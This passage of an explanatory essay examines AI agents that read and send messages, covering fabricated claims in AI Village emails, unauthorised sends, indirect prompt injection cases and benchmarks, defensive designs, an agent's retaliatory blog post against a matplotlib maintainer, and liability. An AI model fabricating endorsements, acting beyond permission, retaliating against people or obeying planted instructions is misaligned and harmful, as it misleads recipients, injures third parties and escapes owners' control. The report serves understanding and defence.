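AI Village's November 2025 review covered about 300 emails, most of which contained errors. It comes closer to showing how often agents make errors, because several agents wrote the emails while pursuing ordinary goals. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Shoshannah Tekofsky identifies the agents' models as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5.

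The agents "attempted to send" 300 emails, according to both Tekofsky and the newsletter edition of AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, though people sometimes repeat the figure as 300 emails sent. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. All 300 emails should count when judging how accurately the agents wrote, but only the few dozen that were delivered should count when judging how many people they bothered.

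The errors can be traced to a misread refusal. One agent had built a tool to help people find out which benefits they could claim, and the agents wrote to charities to promote it. Only Heifer International replied, and it turned them down twice. Sonnet 4.5 took the polite refusal to mean that the charity had reviewed and approved the tool, and told the other agents so. The claim grew over tens of emails until Opus 4.1, which had a note of the refusal in its memory the whole time, was writing that Heifer had validated the tool and was using it around the world.

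The agents did no better when they promoted a puzzle game to journalists. Sonnet 3.7 made up player numbers and testimonials. Tekofsky noticed that most of the agents were accurate at first but grew inaccurate after five to ten emails, so a person who checked only the first few would have thought them far more reliable than they were.

OpenAI's GPT-5 sent seven emails with the same kinds of made-up claims, while the seven from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were truthful. Tekofsky suspects GPT-5 would have become worse with more practice, and nobody knows whether Gemini would have.

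All these models date from 2025. Rabanser and colleagues later found that the newest models they tested break fewer rules and judge their own confidence better, which is encouraging. But consistency had improved little, and none of their tests resembled writing promotional emails for two weeks. AI Village could check whether today's models still make things up by having them write such emails to a test server.

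### Messages nobody authorised

An agent can also send a perfectly good message without permission. Several reports of this appeared in 2026, and they differ a lot in quality.

OpenAI reported in July that one of its models had posted publicly against instructions, and a company has little reason to invent such a story about its own product. The October report that Grok Bot had put its owner's bank details in a company Slack channel rests mainly on what the owner found. A user's claim that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI is weaker still because it is unconfirmed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found in August that agents under test had contacted real people.

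Such reports are hard to turn into a rate of unauthorised messages. If the world's agents sent ten million messages a day and only one in a million was unauthorised, there would still be ten cases a day, and a few would reach the news. The true rate could also be much higher, because owners who never check the Sent folder wouldn't know there was anything to report.

Companies' own pre-release tests would provide better evidence. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had sometimes done things in internal tests that it had no permission to do. People who favour waiting can point out that a leading company was still having this problem with a new model in the autumn. Their opponents can reply that the tests caught the problem and customers never got the model. Both points are fair, but the episode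 undermines the assumption that each new model will stay within its limits better than the last.

### How much evidence would be enough

Once a company has named the error rate it would accept, it can work out how long a trial needs to be.

If errors are independent and each message has a probability p of containing a serious one, the chance of at least one serious error in n messages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.5%, an agent that sends 50 messages a day has a 63% chance of making at least one serious error within four days, or 200 messages. But an owner who tests the same agent on only 20 messages has a 90% chance of seeing no serious errors, so the agent can easily pass a short trial.

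Showing that an agent is good enough takes much longer. By the same rule of three, a company needs about 3,000 messages in a row without a serious error to be 95% confident that such errors affect fewer than one message in 1,000. At fifty messages a day, that takes two months. A company that wants to allow for one error should plan from the start for about 4,750 messages, or about 6,300 to allow for two.

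A good agent can easily fail this test. One that makes a serious error in every 2,000 messages errs half as often as the standard allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 messages without an error. An agent that makes one in every 10,000 passes about three times in four. A failed trial therefore doesn't prove that the agent is worse than the standard, and a company that wants a fair test should probably choose the longer version.

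The two months are also a problem if the model changes. Suppose the supplier replaces it after 2,000 of the 3,000 messages. The last 1,000 show only that the new model's error rate is probably below 0.3%, and how much the earlier ones still count is a matter of judgement. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at intervals even when the model stays the same, because the databases, tools and documents it uses change.

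A company can test each new model faster by keeping 3,000 old customer messages and running the model on them with the mail system disconnected. The agent could finish in hours, but someone would still have to judge its replies, which would take 50 hours at a minute each. Old messages also don't show how customers would have responded to the agent's replies.

Linked errors are a more serious problem, because the arithmetic treats every message as a separate test. Suppose the 3,000 messages belong to 300 conversations of ten messages each, and an agent that misunderstands a customer at the start gets the whole conversation wrong. The company then has only 300 separate tests. If it found no errors, it could conclude only that the agent probably fails in fewer than one conversation in 100. A single mistake can also affect more than ten messages. AI Village's agents misread one charity's reply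 and repeated the mistake in tens of emails. A thousand accurate emails from the week before would not have helped anyone predict this.

To deal with this, a company could count conversations instead of messages and spread the trial over different customers, products and weeks. The trial should also include a day when a policy changes, because every reply about that policy may then be wrong.

Hostile messages are the hardest to cover. An error rate is an average over the messages an agent receives, and most of those come from people who want an honest answer. If one message in 10,000 is an attempt to trick the agent, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 messages contain none at all. A clean record would then be no evidence of how the agent handles an attack. An attacker can also keep trying until a method works, as the researchers did when they impersonated Ash's owner. The attacker can then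 use that method on every other agent that runs on the same model.

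## Whether outsiders can steer an agent through the messages it reads

Anyone who knows the address of an inbox that an agent reads can send the agent text without having the owner's password, and a well-chosen message may change what the agent does next. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker's text arrives inside something the agent reads, whereas in a direct injection the attacker types to the agent in a chat.

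### Why a model has no firm boundary

A language model receives a single run of text and predicts what should come next. For an email agent, that text contains the developer's rules, the owner's request and the messages the agent has opened. Developers can mark which text comes from emails and train the model to ignore any orders in it. The model then follows such orders less often, but it can still follow them.

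Older software had a similar problem, called SQL injection. Attackers typed database commands into forms on websites, and some databases ran them. Programmers fixed this by sending the visitor's words to the database separately from the command, so that the database never runs them.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection. He explains that a model doesn't separate instructions from other text and only predicts the next piece of text. If a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the CV, the recruiter's agent may do so.

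He prefers to think of an agent as a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its powers for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable".

### What an email account adds

Connecting an agent to an email account gives it all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. The old messages are private, anybody can send a new one, and the agent can reply or forward. Owners may not realize they are granting all three when they connect an account.

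The private data includes messages that haven't arrived yet, because an attacker can trigger the password-reset emails that Fowler worries about in *Agentic Email*. Companies face the same risk. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes how an agent that watches a support inbox could pass on login codes for the company's accounts with other services. De Ceukelaire is a founding member of Intigriti, which runs programmes that pay people for reporting security flaws.

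Outsiders can also do harm without stealing anything. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test of the agent in the company's Atlas browser. An automated attacker put a malicious email in the user's inbox, and the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent read the email while doing this and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. The attack required the agent to read untrusted content and be able to send messages, but it didn't require access to secrets. OpenAI then retrained the agent on attacks the automated attacker had found.

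### How often attacks work on workplace agents

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tests agents on imitations of 24 workplace services, including Gmail, Slack and the customer database Salesforce. In each of 215 scenarios, a user makes an ordinary request, and a language model acting as the attacker plants text where the agent will read it. The attacker gets up to five attempts and can adjust its text after each failure. Among eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of attacks that succeeded at least partly, at 32% of scenarios, and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest, at 81%.

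In one scenario, the user asks the agent to update a customer's record and email a summary to the person in charge of the account. Someone has planted a note in the record giving a new address for these summaries, and the agent sends the summary there. The note looks like routine office information, so the agent can't recognize the attack from the wording alone.

In another 50 scenarios, text planted in one service was meant to change what the agent did in another. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 68% of these attacks worked. A calendar invitation or a comment in a shared document can therefore put an agent's email at risk, even if nobody sends the agent a suspicious email.

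The attack success rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Dingeto and Leeney chose the 215 scenarios from 1,731 candidates, keeping only those in which an attack had at least partly worked on Haiku 4.5. They say how the models rank is more meaningful than the rates. Developers have since released successors to the models tested.

Their most useful finding for owners may be that when the user set an explicit limit, such as updating only the description of a task, attempts to make the agent go beyond it worked at most 2% of the time. OpenAI similarly advises users not to tell an agent to review their emails and take "whatever action is needed".

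An agent's standing instructions, known as its system prompt, can matter even more. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested 11 models with ten system prompts, having them decide whether to follow the link in each of 2,000 invented emails, half of them phishing. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, let through fewer than 1% of the phishing emails when the prompt put security first, and 97% when it stressed efficiency.

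The study tested ordinary phishing emails, written to fool people, rather than prompt injection. But it does show how a rule that works well in a test can fail against someone who knows it. The best prompts told the model to compare the sender's domain with the link's, and with one of them GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing emails. When attackers registered a domain and used it for both the sender and the link, the detection rate for prompts of this kind fell by up to half. The test also made the rule look more reliable than it would be in practice, because the two domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate emails, a much higher share than in most people's inboxes.

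### One attempt and many

Developers publish attack success rates in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the card Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July. On a benchmark of indirect attacks from the security company Gray Swan, an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The figures for Opus 4.8, an earlier model, were 0.5% and 5.5%.

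Other companies' models did much worse. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the model family behind the Muse agent. The benchmark had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

If each attempt on Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3%. The measured rate is lower because the attempts aren't independent. An attacker who has failed several times has probably picked a task the model handles well, so the next attempt is likely to fail too.

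Repeated attempts show more clearly that some cases are more vulnerable than others. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model, released in late 2025, worked 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. Instead, more than a third of the cases withstood all 100 attempts. An owner who knows only the average can't tell how vulnerable their own agent is.

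Attackers can also spread their attempts over many people. If an attacker sends one email to 10,000 inboxes, and each inbox's agent has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, about 20 agents will obey, and no owner will see more than one suspicious message.

OpenAI reports direct and indirect attacks separately, and the indirect ones matter more for email. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI's 7 October figures for a newer model, given in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), amount to failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. If the tests are comparable, the rate for indirect attacks fell by about a quarter in two months. At the newer rate, an attacker who wrote to 100 such agents could still expect to control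 about three.

Attack success rates also depend on how an agent works. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a coding test. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, attacks worked 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards outside the model reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

Opus 5 did far better in a browser. Without extra safeguards, 3.7% of attacks succeeded. With them, none succeeded in 129 scenarios, and The Decoder ran an article titled *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the rule of three, however, zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%.

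A low attack success rate also means little if the attacker in the test was weak. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) covers an automated attacker that OpenAI trained. OpenAI tested it against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the arena from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. The automated attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios, while human attackers succeeded in a small share. It also got an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to sell an expensive item for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

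OpenAI now trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, and according to *GPT-Red* (OpenAI, 2026), its latest models score too well on the commonly used tests for those tests to reveal much. But *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may repeat one attack many times. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

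### Flaws in products that people were using

In 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that they called EchoLeak. According to Dingeto and Leeney, a malicious email could make Copilot leak a user's data without the user doing anything. Avoiding suspicious links would not have protected the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

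A different flaw that year affected customer service agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. In a demonstration, an attacker got one to reveal everything it could reach, including a company's entire customer database. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter by one of the researchers, lists the flaw as fixed and mentions a reward of $8,000. "Fixed" here means only that the injection they used no longer works, and others might still work.

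The chatbot flaws that Ayoub and De Ceukelaire reported in 2026 affect people who never contacted the company. Many support chatbots can email a customer a copy of the conversation, and some continue the conversation by email. One of these chatbots didn't properly check who was writing to it, so De Ceukelaire could pose as someone else and make it send that person a phishing email. The email would come from the company's real support address, so the recipient would have had good reason to trust it.

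De Ceukelaire's research earned more than $50,000 in rewards over a few weekends, so companies evidently took at least some of his reports seriously. He and Ayoub don't say which flaws the companies fixed. Several of the flaws were ordinary programming mistakes in how a system checked identities. The agent made these mistakes worse because it could act on what it was told, but a developer can fix them completely.

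### Two readings of the same progress

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. The company was no more hopeful about filters the following March. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the tricks con artists use on employees. Spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie. In testing, one email attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked on ChatGPT half the time.

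Optimists can point to the falling rates. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". Supporters of letting agents send messages can add that people can be manipulated too. In studies Litvak cites, 9% to 20% of people fell for simulated phishing. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would.

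Both readings can be right, because a problem can become rare without going away. How much the remaining risk matters depends on what an attacker would gain by succeeding, and attackers will try harder where there is more to steal. David C concludes that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate that risk.

### Designs that limit the damage, and what they cost

Filters are the easiest defence to add, since they scan incoming text without changing what the agent may do. Dingeto and Leeney built one and tested it on attacks that had already worked. It cut the success rate from about 87% to 11%, while a filter from Meta detected none of the attacks in a separate test. But Dingeto and Leeney were testing their own product, and it detected fewer attacks when another company's model had written them. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* calls filters at best a safety net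 against known attacks, which seems fair.

A stronger approach is to remove part of the trifecta:

- **Without private data**, an agent can tell strangers a shop's opening hours but can't look up their orders. An outsider could still make it send phishing emails in the shop's name.
- **Without untrusted content**, it can work on mail from known colleagues but can't answer new customers. A colleague may also forward a stranger's email, attack included.
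- **Without a way to send information out**, it can sort mail and write drafts, but somebody has to be there to send them.

Meta's "Rule of Two", from October 2025, turns this into a general policy. Within one session, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, reach sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. If it needs all three, a person should supervise it. The rule is broader than the trifecta because it covers harmful changes, such as deleting files, as well as leaks. However, an agent that writes to strangers but has no access to private data satisfies the rule and can still send phishing emails.

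Developers can also separate the part of the system that reads from the part that acts. Suppose an owner asks an agent to move Thursday's delivery and put the new date in the calendar. One model receives only the owner's request and plans the steps, including whom to email. A second model, which has no tools, reads the supplier's reply and returns only a date. A malicious reply could produce a false date, but it couldn't add a recipient or make the agent forward the owner's mail.

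Keeping the planning model from reading messages does little harm when the agent's steps are predictable. It is a serious limitation when the right step depends on what an email says. If a supplier writes that a colleague now handles deliveries and gives her address, the planning model never reads that sentence, so the agent has to stop and ask. An owner who wants an agent to "deal with my inbox" would get little of what they wanted.

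Software can enforce a similar separation by tracking where each piece of information came from. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions FIDES, a Microsoft design of this kind. It might let an agent put a stranger's words in a summary for the owner but block any email whose recipient came from those words. The check doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. But it will also block some honest requests, because the software can't distinguish a customer who asks for a copy to go to her accountant from an attacker.

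David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While an agent is processing someone's text, it should have no more power than that person. A customer's email could then make a shop's agent show that customer's order, but nobody else's. The Record notes that the rule's author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". For customer service the loss seems modest, since customers mostly ask about their own affairs. A personal assistant would lose much more, because it could do almost nothing in its owner's accounts while processing a stranger's message.

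Some companies let agents act with their own broad permissions rather than those of the employee making the request. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* reports a month of attacks on two such agents that a company's employees were using in Slack. A junior employee could get the agents to do things that the employee had no right to do.

All these designs assume that the owner's instructions come from the owner. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) tested an OpenClaw agent that took its owner's orders through Telegram. In a scenario where an attacker had taken over the owner's Telegram account, the agent gave up a token for another of the owner's accounts. Separating the reader from the actor wouldn't have helped, because the malicious orders arrived through the trusted channel.

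### Whether it is enough to stop outgoing messages

Removing an agent's ability to send messages would have prevented the resignation letter and the phishing emails from the support address. It also stops an attacker who writes to 10,000 inboxes from collecting data from any of them while the owners are asleep. It probably prevents more harm than any other single change an owner could make, but information can still get out in several ways.

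An agent can leak data just by opening a web page, because the address it requests may contain the data. OpenAI has a safeguard against this, which it describes as one layer among several. In the support inbox case, the login code would have left through such a request, not by email. Removing the browser may not prevent this kind of leak. When Kirk and Daly gave an agent no browser, it used a command-line program to reach the website.

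The owner can also carry out the attack unknowingly. In some scenarios in *AgentRedBench*, the agent only had to read and summarise the calendar, which the owner had authorised. The summary then included a planted link, with harmless-looking text for the owner to click on.

Drafts carry a similar risk. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found that hidden text in an email could make the assistant in Google's Chrome browser draft a reply that would send a login code to the attacker. Chrome's security programme marked the report "Won't Fix". They also show that an email can contain one version for the person and another for the agent, so someone who checks the draft against the original may see nothing wrong.

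Fowler's boxed agent avoids much of this, since it has no internet connection and writes its drafts in plain text. An outsider could still get it to draft a reply with the wrong bank account number, and the owner would have to notice that before pressing Send.

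## What recipients bear, and who answers for an agent's message

People deciding whether to let an agent send messages usually weigh the time it will save them against the trouble it might cause them. Recipients have no part in that decision, although they spend time on the messages and can lose much more. Economists call such effects on people outside a decision externalities.

### A sum in minutes

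Suppose the owner of a small factory wants a cheaper supplier of cardboard boxes. She spends ten minutes telling an agent to write to 300 companies, and three of them make useful offers, which saves her two hours of searching. She is 110 minutes better off. But if each company spends one minute opening the email and deciding what to do with it, the 297 that gain nothing lose almost five hours between them. Unless the other three gain a lot, the companies lose about three hours more than she gains.

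Writing the emails herself, at two minutes each, would have taken ten hours, so she would probably have emailed only the dozen most likely companies. An agent removes the effort that used to limit how many strangers a person contacted.

Draft-only access restores some of that effort. If she has to read each of the 300 drafts for a minute before pressing Send, she spends 300 minutes to save 120, so she will cut the list. This is a reason to keep a person at the last step even if the agent never makes a mistake, but it doesn't hold if she presses Send without reading. The reason is also much weaker in customer service, where the recipient wrote first and wants an answer.

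### Random acts of kindness

AI Village's email to Rob Pike was one of many. On Christmas Day 2025, the project's agents had the goal "do random acts of kindness", and several decided to thank people by email. In its own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *F*** You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, AI Village described "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers".

In the logs that Willison recovered, one agent, Claude Opus 4.5, recorded emails to Anders Hejlsberg of Microsoft at 10:14, to Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language, at 10:28, and to Pike at 10:43. It then started looking for a fourth person to thank. Another agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, thanked the Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches programming to researchers, and added that no reply was needed.

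The email to Pike praised his work on Go, the Plan 9 operating system and the UTF-8 text standard. He posted a screenshot on Bluesky with a string of expletives and wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." He accused the people behind such systems of ruining the planet and society while having their "vile machines" thank him for striving for simpler software. He didn't complain about losing time or any mistake in the email. Van Rossum and another programmer, Dan Abramov, complained too.

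Adam Binksmith of AI Village replied that he thought the time wasted would be "pretty minimal". He was right on the numbers, since even 300 emails at a minute each would take five hours in total, spread over 300 people. But the time stays minimal only while few others do the same. If 1,000 owners gave their agents this goal and the agents all picked the same 300 famous programmers, each programmer would get 1,000 thank-you notes. Reading them would take about 17 hours, though each owner could truthfully say that their own agent had taken only a minute of anyone's time.

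Minutes are also a poor measure of how the email affected Pike, as Binksmith partly accepted. He acknowledged that Pike had a strong negative experience, and reported that the agents were so far obeying the new instruction not to send unsolicited email. According to the project's summary, the agents then started building a prototype that would let people opt in. That would remove most of the burden on strangers, since only people who wanted a note from an AI would get one.

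Binksmith still defended the experiment. Hawking, in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*, quotes him as saying that it is "generally valuable and important" to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals. That may well be true, but the experiment informed his team and its readers by taking up the attention of people who had never heard of the project.

### A blog post after a rejection

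An agent can do more harm by writing about someone than by writing to them. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the code faster. Shambaugh closed the request, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). It had searched his earlier contributions for material and also accused him of hypocrisy and selfishness, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*.

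Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in any new code because its volunteers can't keep up otherwise. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* describes them as facing a "tidal wave" of AI-generated code. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he had also reserved the task the agent attempted for beginners. He took longer to describe it and measure the possible gain than he would have taken to make the change himself, because he wanted somebody to learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

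The attack persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally when people had followed a link to the agent's blog instead of reading his account or the full discussion. This is his impression of comments about himself, but his explanation is convincing. An agent can produce an accusation in moments, while checking it means reading the whole history.

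Shambaugh then had to deal with a second false account, when the technology site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations he had never written. The site later admitted that AI had fabricated them.

At first nobody knew who ran the agent. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that its owner came forward anonymously in mid-February, apologised, and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software without help. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces part of the owner's statement, which says the owner told the agent to blog often and manage its own scheduled tasks, and usually replied "you respond, dont ask me" when it mentioned a comment on its code.

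The owner denies ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it. One line of the owner's statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but the lines around it suggest a "not" is missing. The agent's settings included the line "Don't stand down", and the owner couldn't say which model had added or changed some of the lines, according to a passage quoted on Hacker News. Since the owner is anonymous, outsiders can't easily check any of this. The owner also hasn't explained why the agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

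Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference whether a person prompted the attack, because either way one owner could now do the same to thousands of people. That is true for the victims, but the difference matters a good deal when judging the owner, because ordering an attack is worse than failing to prevent one. Even by the owner's own account, however, the owner chose to let an agent publish anything about real people without anyone reading it first.

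The owner had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine and given it separate accounts, so it couldn't leak the owner's personal data. Security advisers recommended much the same for OpenClaw. This setup protected the owner well but did nothing to protect Shambaugh.

### People whose words an agent reads

Some people lose privacy even though an agent never messages them. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters report of 18 November, describes a Meta employee whose Muse agent reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The employee couldn't recall giving Muse access to Signal. A colleague replied that on Android phones Muse had permission to read notifications by default.

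Reuters then ran tests with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. When they asked Muse to read Signal messages on an Android phone, it took the text from notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and tools meant for people with disabilities. An iPhone blocked the same requests. Muse hadn't broken Signal's encryption, which protects messages while they travel. Shivam explains in *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy* that a phone has to decrypt a message to show it, and software with the right permissions can then read it.

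Meta called the cases Reuters raised "isolated incidents" and said Muse can use other apps only with permissions people explicitly grant. It also told Ars Technica that employees and the public use different versions of Muse, according to UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*. This difference could explain some of the complaints, but probably not the Signal access, since people outside the company reproduced it. Apple closed that access route on its laptops that week. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, which carries the same Reuters report, adds that Apple and Google were considering further controls.

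Meta's answer about permissions also concerns only the owner. Even if the employee had agreed to everything, her sister hadn't.

Other employees reported that Muse had sent them what looked like strangers' conversations and bank balances. Meta said the model had made up many of these, and Reuters couldn't establish whether any were real. If some were real, people who had trusted their own agent with their finances had their details sent to someone else.

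Signal responded on 20 November, when its president announced in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (Whittaker, 2026) that the app would block screenshots by default on Apple's latest iPhone software, and on Android when it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen. Whittaker calls the remedy "incomplete". Users can switch it off, Signal can't offer it on Apple's laptops, and an agent might still find messages in a device's files.

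The block doesn't cover notifications either, as Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* points out, so it wouldn't have stopped Muse from reading the sister's message on an Android phone. It also protects a conversation only if everyone in it leaves the block on. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* notes that this problem is older than AI, because anyone you write to could always show your message to others. But a friend who does that usually chooses which message to show and to whom, while an agent may read everything and send it to a company's servers without the friend thinking about it.

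Draft-only access gives these people little protection, because the harm comes from the agent's ability to read email, which every version of an email assistant needs. Letting the agent send as well makes the harm worse, since it could then repeat the sister's words to anyone.

### What a label can and can't do

One proposal for protecting recipients is to require agents to identify themselves. Recipients could then ignore messages from agents, and an agent's owner couldn't pass off software's output as personal attention.

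The email Pike received was labeled as coming from an AI, and he was still furious, perhaps partly because of the label. People value a thank-you note largely because somebody took the trouble to write it, and Willison thinks one from an AI can't feel meaningful. Without the label, Pike might have been pleased, but only because he had been misled about who wrote it.

People seem to mind a label less when they want something from the exchange, as the Philippine job applicants did, than when someone is trying to sell to them. But if many recipients of a sales message would refuse to deal with an agent, they need the label to make that choice, and the owner's lost sales are no reason to drop it.

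A label is weaker protection against persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Someone who reads "this message comes from an AI" may not realise that the sender could be better at changing their mind than any salesperson they have met. Donors may be happy with what they gave, so the result doesn't in itself show harm. But it means that one minute per message could be far too low an estimate of the burden on a recipient if the agent is selling something they will regret buying.

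Labels also tend to leave out the owner, which is partly why some people blamed Anthropic for the email to Pike. In Shambaugh's case, people could tell that MJ Rathbun was an agent but had nobody to complain to. A more useful label would name the owner and give recipients a way to stop further messages. Honest owners could easily add this, but dishonest ones would leave it out.

### Who answers

A Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), settled a simple version of the question. A man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution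 Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning would fit a shop whose agent promises a customer a refund on WhatsApp. The shop chose to use the software, and the customer has no reason to trust it less than the shop's website.

Bruce Schneier, the security technologist, reaches a similar answer by comparing an agent to a dog. If a dog bites someone, its owner is responsible, he said in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, and "You can't say 'not my fault, the dog went rogue.'" By that reasoning, the excuse Air Canada tried fails. It is less clear who counts as the owner of a personal agent like Muse. The person who runs Muse seems to fit, and Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what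 the agent does. But Schneier directs his criticism at "corporations deploying autonomous AIs", which sounds more like Meta.

The comparison also fails because Meta, unlike a breeder who has sold a dog, still controls its product. It runs Muse on its own servers, chooses the model, writes the permission prompts and can change any of them overnight. Its terms of service are an agreement with its users, so they shouldn't decide what Meta owes to a stranger who never accepted them.

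A reasonable way to divide responsibility is to ask who could most easily have prevented the harm:

- **AI Village's emails:** the project's team chose the goal and gave the agents email accounts. Anthropic only supplied a model.
- **The attack on Shambaugh:** the owner could have read the post first, or stopped the agent the next day. The owner also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.
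- **Muse and Signal:** Meta decided how broadly to interpret permissions that users gave during set-up. Apple and Google control what those permissions allow.
- **Grok Bot's background checks:** xAI started them, and until November owners had no way to turn them off.

The party that could have acted differs from case to case, so a rule that always blames the owner, or always the developer, would often miss it. Sometimes both could have acted, as when Matt Robb gave Muse a broad permission through a prompt that Meta later promised to make clearer.

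American courts have begun to consider what developers owe to people described in their models' output. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025. ChatGPT had given a journalist false information that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money. The journalist didn't believe it, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Those facts helped OpenAI, but similar arguments would help an agent's owner much less. People who found the blog post about Shambaugh hadn't accepted any warnings, and some of them believed it.

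In a larger case that is still pending, California and other states are suing OpenAI over its safety measures. California's complaint of 17 November cites the July attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. A ruling could do a lot to clarify how carefully developers must test agents, but it may not help much in dividing responsibility between owner and developer, because OpenAI was both in that incident.

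### Whether liability would make owners count the cost

Owners would have a reason to consider the harm their agents do to recipients if they had to pay for it. If everyone's time is worth $30 an hour, or 50 cents a minute, the factory owner's 300 emails save her $55 worth of time and cost the 297 uninterested companies $148.50. She would send far fewer emails if she had to pay those companies for their time.

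In practice she won't have to, because almost nobody would go to court over 50 cents. Liability works best when one person suffers a substantial loss and knows whom to sue, as in the Air Canada case. A company that answers customers under its own name can therefore expect to pay for some of its agent's worst errors, so it has a reason to test the agent before using it.

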